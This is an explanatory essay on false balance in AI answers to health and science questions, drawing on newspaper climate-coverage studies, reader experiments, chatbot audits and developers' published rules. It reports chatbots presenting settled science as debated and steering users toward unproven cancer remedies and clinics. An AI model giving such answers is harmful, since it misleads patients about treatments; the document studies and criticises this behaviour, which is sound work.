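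ConflictBench has no expert check of this kind. It tests whether software can detect a conflict, but not whether answers with lower ConflictScores give readers a more accurate picture. Two older language models labeled its real web pages. A more direct test would use questions about treatments covered by recent systematic reviews. Specialists who had read the reviews would judge whether each answer was misleading, and other people would read only the answer and estimate how likely the treatment was to work. If answers with better scores didn't bring readers closer to the reviews' conclusions, developers would have little reason to train models on those scores.

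## When presenting both sides misrepresents the evidence

A model that learns to mention contrary findings can overcorrect into false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one of them. If an answer gives the three favourable supplement trials and the nine failures equal standing, it discloses the failures but leaves the reader thinking that researchers are evenly split. False balance exaggerates the evidence for the weaker side rather than hiding evidence, as cherry-picking does. Either can happen in an answer whose citations are all genuine, and the vague hedge that gets a perfect ConflictScore is often a case of false balance.

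### What a quota does to the numbers

Suppose a developer tries to prevent one-sided answers by requiring the same number of studies from each side. The table shows the result for the supplement and for a second treatment with one favourable trial and 19 failures. The last two columns assume, as before, that a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

| All trials (for, against) | Share in favour | Trials cited (for, against) | Share in favour among those cited | What the cited trials suggest | What all the trials suggest |
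|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9 | 25% | 2, 2 | 50% | 11 to 1 that it works | 300 to 1 that it doesn't |
| 1, 19 | 5% | 1, 1 | 50% | 3.4 to 1 that it works | Hundreds of billions to 1 that it doesn't |

The even quota doubles the favourable share in the first row and multiplies it by ten in the second. An even split distorts the evidence more when the evidence is more lopsided.

An even split isn't neutral either. On these assumptions, a favourable trial is 16 times as likely if the treatment works, while a failed trial is only 4.75 times as likely if it doesn't. Two of each therefore favour the treatment by 16²/4.75², or about 11 to 1. Most readers won't do this calculation and will make the smaller mistake of seeing a tie.

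Even a useless treatment will often have a favourable study to fill such a quota. If 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a favourable result, the chance that at least one gets such a result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A system that had to cite one study per side could then describe most of these treatments as disputed. Yang and colleagues did reduce the slant of their answers by fixing the number of documents from each side, but they tested controversial topics, where an even split is easier to defend.

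### Climate coverage in American newspapers

Much of the research on false balance concerns journalism. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Of the 636 news stories sampled, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

Of the 340 articles, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35.29% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific position. Only 5.88% presented the human contribution alone, and 6.18% stressed the doubts about it. Boykoff and Boykoff took the scientific position from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The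 newspapers' balanced coverage differed significantly from that position every year from 1990 onwards.

They don't attribute this to reporters' politics. They cite earlier work arguing that reporters often present both sides instead of checking whether a claim is true, because a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to check. An AI system could fall into the same habit, since it is easier to write that studies disagree than to work out which are better.

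The study coded articles, so it can't show what readers came to believe. A post on the blog Inkstain, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), points out that surveys had repeatedly found that the US public accepted the scientific consensus. A later post, Inkstain (2008), acknowledges that journalists had a false balance problem but says the paper confuses what the science says with what should be done about it. Boykoff and Boykoff had also coded newspaper coverage of the choice between mandatory and voluntary action, which isn't a purely scientific question.

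Newspapers seem to have largely dropped the habit. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* covers 4,856 articles published by 17 sources in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Its lead author, Lucy McAllister, told the science magazine Cosmos that nine out of ten stories described the human contribution to climate change accurately, although historically conservative outlets did significantly worse. The two studies covered different newspapers, so their results don't measure a fall from 53% to 10%.

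### What readers conclude from two sides

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles. Some read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, some read only one side, and some read about an unrelated subject. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the loss of certainty, though the experiment did not vary that belief separately.

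Quoting one expert from each side can distort people's impression of expert consensus even when they know how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two of the experts, one from each side. The comments made people worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel agreed from those on which it was split. They also made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

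This finding suggests that an answer could still mislead readers if it says "nine of 12 trials found no reduction" and then describes one trial from each side at equal length. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiments on climate change, false balance lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, but statements about the weight of evidence reduced the effect. Perhaps explaining what a tally means works better than giving the tally alone, but this is a guess, because the two studies used different subjects and materials. Neither study tested AI answers, which people may trust more or less than a newspaper.

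### The audit of five chatbots

In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers and judged 49.6% of the 250 problematic (30% somewhat, 19.6% highly). Overall quality did not differ significantly among the chatbots.

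The experts counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, the scoring covered accuracy and completeness, with particular attention to whether an answer balanced scientific and unscientific claims regardless of the evidence. The 49.6% of answers rated problematic therefore also includes answers that were simply wrong or incomplete, so it isn't a rate of false balance.

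HealthDay (2026) reports that chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often said these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed people to clinics offering such treatments. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), Tiller said that Grok's answer on COVID-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance". The answer gave the impression of a debate about vaccines that, by scientific consensus, help to prevent severe illness and death.

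The format of the question may explain part of this. The open-ended prompts, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. If half of the questions were of each kind, the rates were 32% and 7%. A list gives every item much the same prominence, so one sentence of warning followed by six remedies leaves most of the space to the remedies. But someone who asks for alternatives to chemotherapy does want a list of them. A better answer would include what happens to patients who choose the alternatives over chemotherapy, and might separate remedies that ease side effects from those sold as cures.

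Caveats did not solve the problem. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, quotes the audit as criticizing "hedging language that provided false balance". She also reports that the number of answers that recommended consulting a health professional ranged from 28 of 50 for ChatGPT to 44 of 50 for Gemini. The total across all the chatbots was 179 of 250, or 72%. Such advice is sensible, but readers can't learn from it which treatment has good evidence behind it.

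The audit probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers. The team wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that many real questions are not like that. The models they tested are also well out of date. The press release describes chatbots as answering from their training data by default, so the results may be weak evidence about products that search before answering.

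The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Health agencies have worked hard to rebut myths about vaccines, and models may have less such text about sports supplements to learn from. *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found a pattern that fits this explanation. ChatGPT stated the consensus on climate change and COVID-19 vaccines very firmly. It was less firm on genetically modified food, calling the subject one of "ongoing research and debate" before adding that the consensus was that the food is generally safe.

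### Newer models

Tests of newer chatbots have mostly covered other faults. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained something inaccurate or misleading. None from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did, and no answer was potentially harmful. This looks much better than the 2025 audit, but few people campaign against wrist treatment, so the subject gives a chatbot little opportunity for false balance.

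*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* covers one of the audit's weak areas, with models such as GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team asked the same question ten times and recorded which points appeared. On one question, Gemini 3 Flash compared pros and cons in nine of the ten runs, but this count doesn't show whether the model gave each side the right weight.

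Agreement with clinical guidelines is probably the closest measure of false balance, because guideline writers have already weighed the evidence. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* measured this for five chatbots on diabetic nerve pain. The chatbots differed more in agreement with guidelines than in accuracy or how easy their advice was to act on, and all five gave some unsafe or potentially unsafe advice. An answer that listed an unproven remedy beside a recommended drug would presumably score lower on this measure, but so would one that gave the wrong dose.

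Asking current products the 2025 questions again, and scoring false balance separately, would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the problem has shrunk.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules distinguish settled questions from contested ones. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, said that a model should describe significant views fairly, each in its strongest reasonable form, and explain how much evidence supports each. On factual questions without significant disagreement, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should just give a clear answer. If the user insists on another view, the model should acknowledge that view and point out that it lacks empirical support. On moral questions, the model should generally set out the perspectives without picking one, except where basic rights are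 clearly violated.

Similarly, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally to keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. It adds that this does not justify false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

These rules leave the hard step, classifying the question, to the model. Tests of even-handedness don't check that step very well. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and had another model grade whether the two replies were equally helpful. That is a sensible test for essays for and against a tax cut, but equally persuasive essays arguing that vaccines do and do not cause autism would be a fault, at least if the user wanted to know the truth.

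### How much space each side should get

Equal space is the easiest rule to follow because it doesn't require anyone to judge who is right. That is an advantage if the system judges badly. Even the best model in Polzak and colleagues' test reached the same conclusion as the systematic reviews less than two-thirds of the time, and a confident wrong verdict may do more damage than wrongly presenting the two sides as equal. But the quota arithmetic is a strong argument against equal space on factual questions, and equal space also benefits anyone who can get a single dissenting study published.

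An answer can avoid false balance by giving each side space in proportion to its evidence. If a quarter of a supplement's trials succeeded, an answer with room for four trials would cite one success and three failures. However, the system needs the results of every trial to get the proportions right. Proportional space also fails when the minority is very small. If one trial contradicts 19 others, its share of four citations is only a fifth of a citation, so the answer would omit it, even if it was the only trial large enough to detect a dangerous side effect.

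The third option is to give a verdict and name the best evidence against it. For the supplement, this might read: "It probably does not lower blood pressure. Nine of 12 equally good trials found no reduction, although three found one." This tells a patient what to conclude and gives a sceptic something to look up. Because it is also short, the contrary evidence is less likely to take up half the answer.

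Asking for a verdict has its own risk, because models can settle on one too early. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports on a second study, in which 21 models had to reason about patients from limited information. The researchers wrote that the models tended to "collapse prematurely into single answers", and they were wrong 80% of the time, though they did well with more complete information. Requiring a verdict every time would make this worse, so "the evidence is too weak to say" has to be an acceptable verdict. A model could also present a weak objection as the strongest one, and a reader would have no way to notice.

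On factual questions, giving the verdict along with the strongest contrary finding still seems the best of the three options, if the system has a reasonably complete set of studies. Otherwise, it should describe how it searched and offer a weaker conclusion. Koehler's results suggest keeping the contrary finding brief and stating the overall count in the same sentence.

### Who decides that a question is settled

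All of this assumes that someone can say which questions are settled. Boykoff and Boykoff relied on the IPCC, and Tiller and colleagues on two experts per field. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, called Boykoff and Boykoff's argument "a case for censorship in favor of special interests" in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*. That seems too strong, since an answer can report a minority view along with how little support it has. But whoever decides that a question is settled gains power over what millions of people read, and the America.gov chatbot shows that a government could make that decision.

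It may help to treat settledness as a matter of degree. One way to measure it is to count the new opposing results needed to reverse the conclusion. On the assumptions above, each new favourable trial multiplies the odds that a treatment works by 16. The odds against the supplement are 300 to 1, so three favourable trials would overturn them (16³ = 4,096). The treatment with one success and 19 failures would need ten. By this measure the supplement is doubtful rather than settled, and an answer should say that it "probably" doesn't work. Real studies aren't independent, so these numbers are rough, but the comparison is still useful.

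A developer could have the system base this judgement on recent systematic reviews and cite them with their dates, so that readers could see who made the judgement and whether it was out of date. For most questions no review exists, so the system has to estimate and should sound less sure.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

In medicine, both errors can injure people. Michael Foote, a cancer doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering who was not involved in the audit, told NBC News that some alternative medicines damage the liver and that others harm patients who rely on them instead of conventional treatment. Hiding a real warning can be just as harmful.

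How much prominence a doubtful warning deserves depends on what is at stake as well as on how likely it is to be true. Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes in every 1,000 patients, and a disputed study suggests that it causes a number of equally serious bleeds. A patient should stop taking it if

chance that the study is right × bleeds it predicts per 1,000 > 20

If the study predicts 40 bleeds, the patient should stop taking the drug only if the chance that the study is right is above 50%. If it predicts 200, anything above 10% is enough. Suppose the true chance is 5%. The patient should keep taking the drug in both cases, but an answer that makes the study look as credible as the research against it might lead the patient to think the chance is near 50%, and with 200 predicted bleeds the patient would stop. If the true chance were 15%, an answer that left out a study predicting 200 bleeds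 would lead the patient to keep taking the drug when they should stop. Which error is worse depends on the case, and an answer that gives a fair idea of the chance is better than either.

Questions of value are different because trials can't settle them. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who considered equal weight a fundamental check on bias in coverage of political and social issues, and a mistake only when reporters apply it to science. On questions of value, the main danger comes from verdicts in AI answers, because one widely used product could push a large part of the public towards its developer's opinions. Giving each side equal space does less harm, though someone still has to decide which views deserve inclusion.

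Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a country should ban bottled water depends partly on how bottled and tap water compare in environmental impact, and partly on how much convenience people should give up. An answer could reach a conclusion about the environmental impact and present both sides fairly on convenience. Inkstain's complaint about the climate study applies to AI systems too. They shouldn't treat a consensus about the facts as settling the policy, or make the facts look uncertain because people disagree about the policy.
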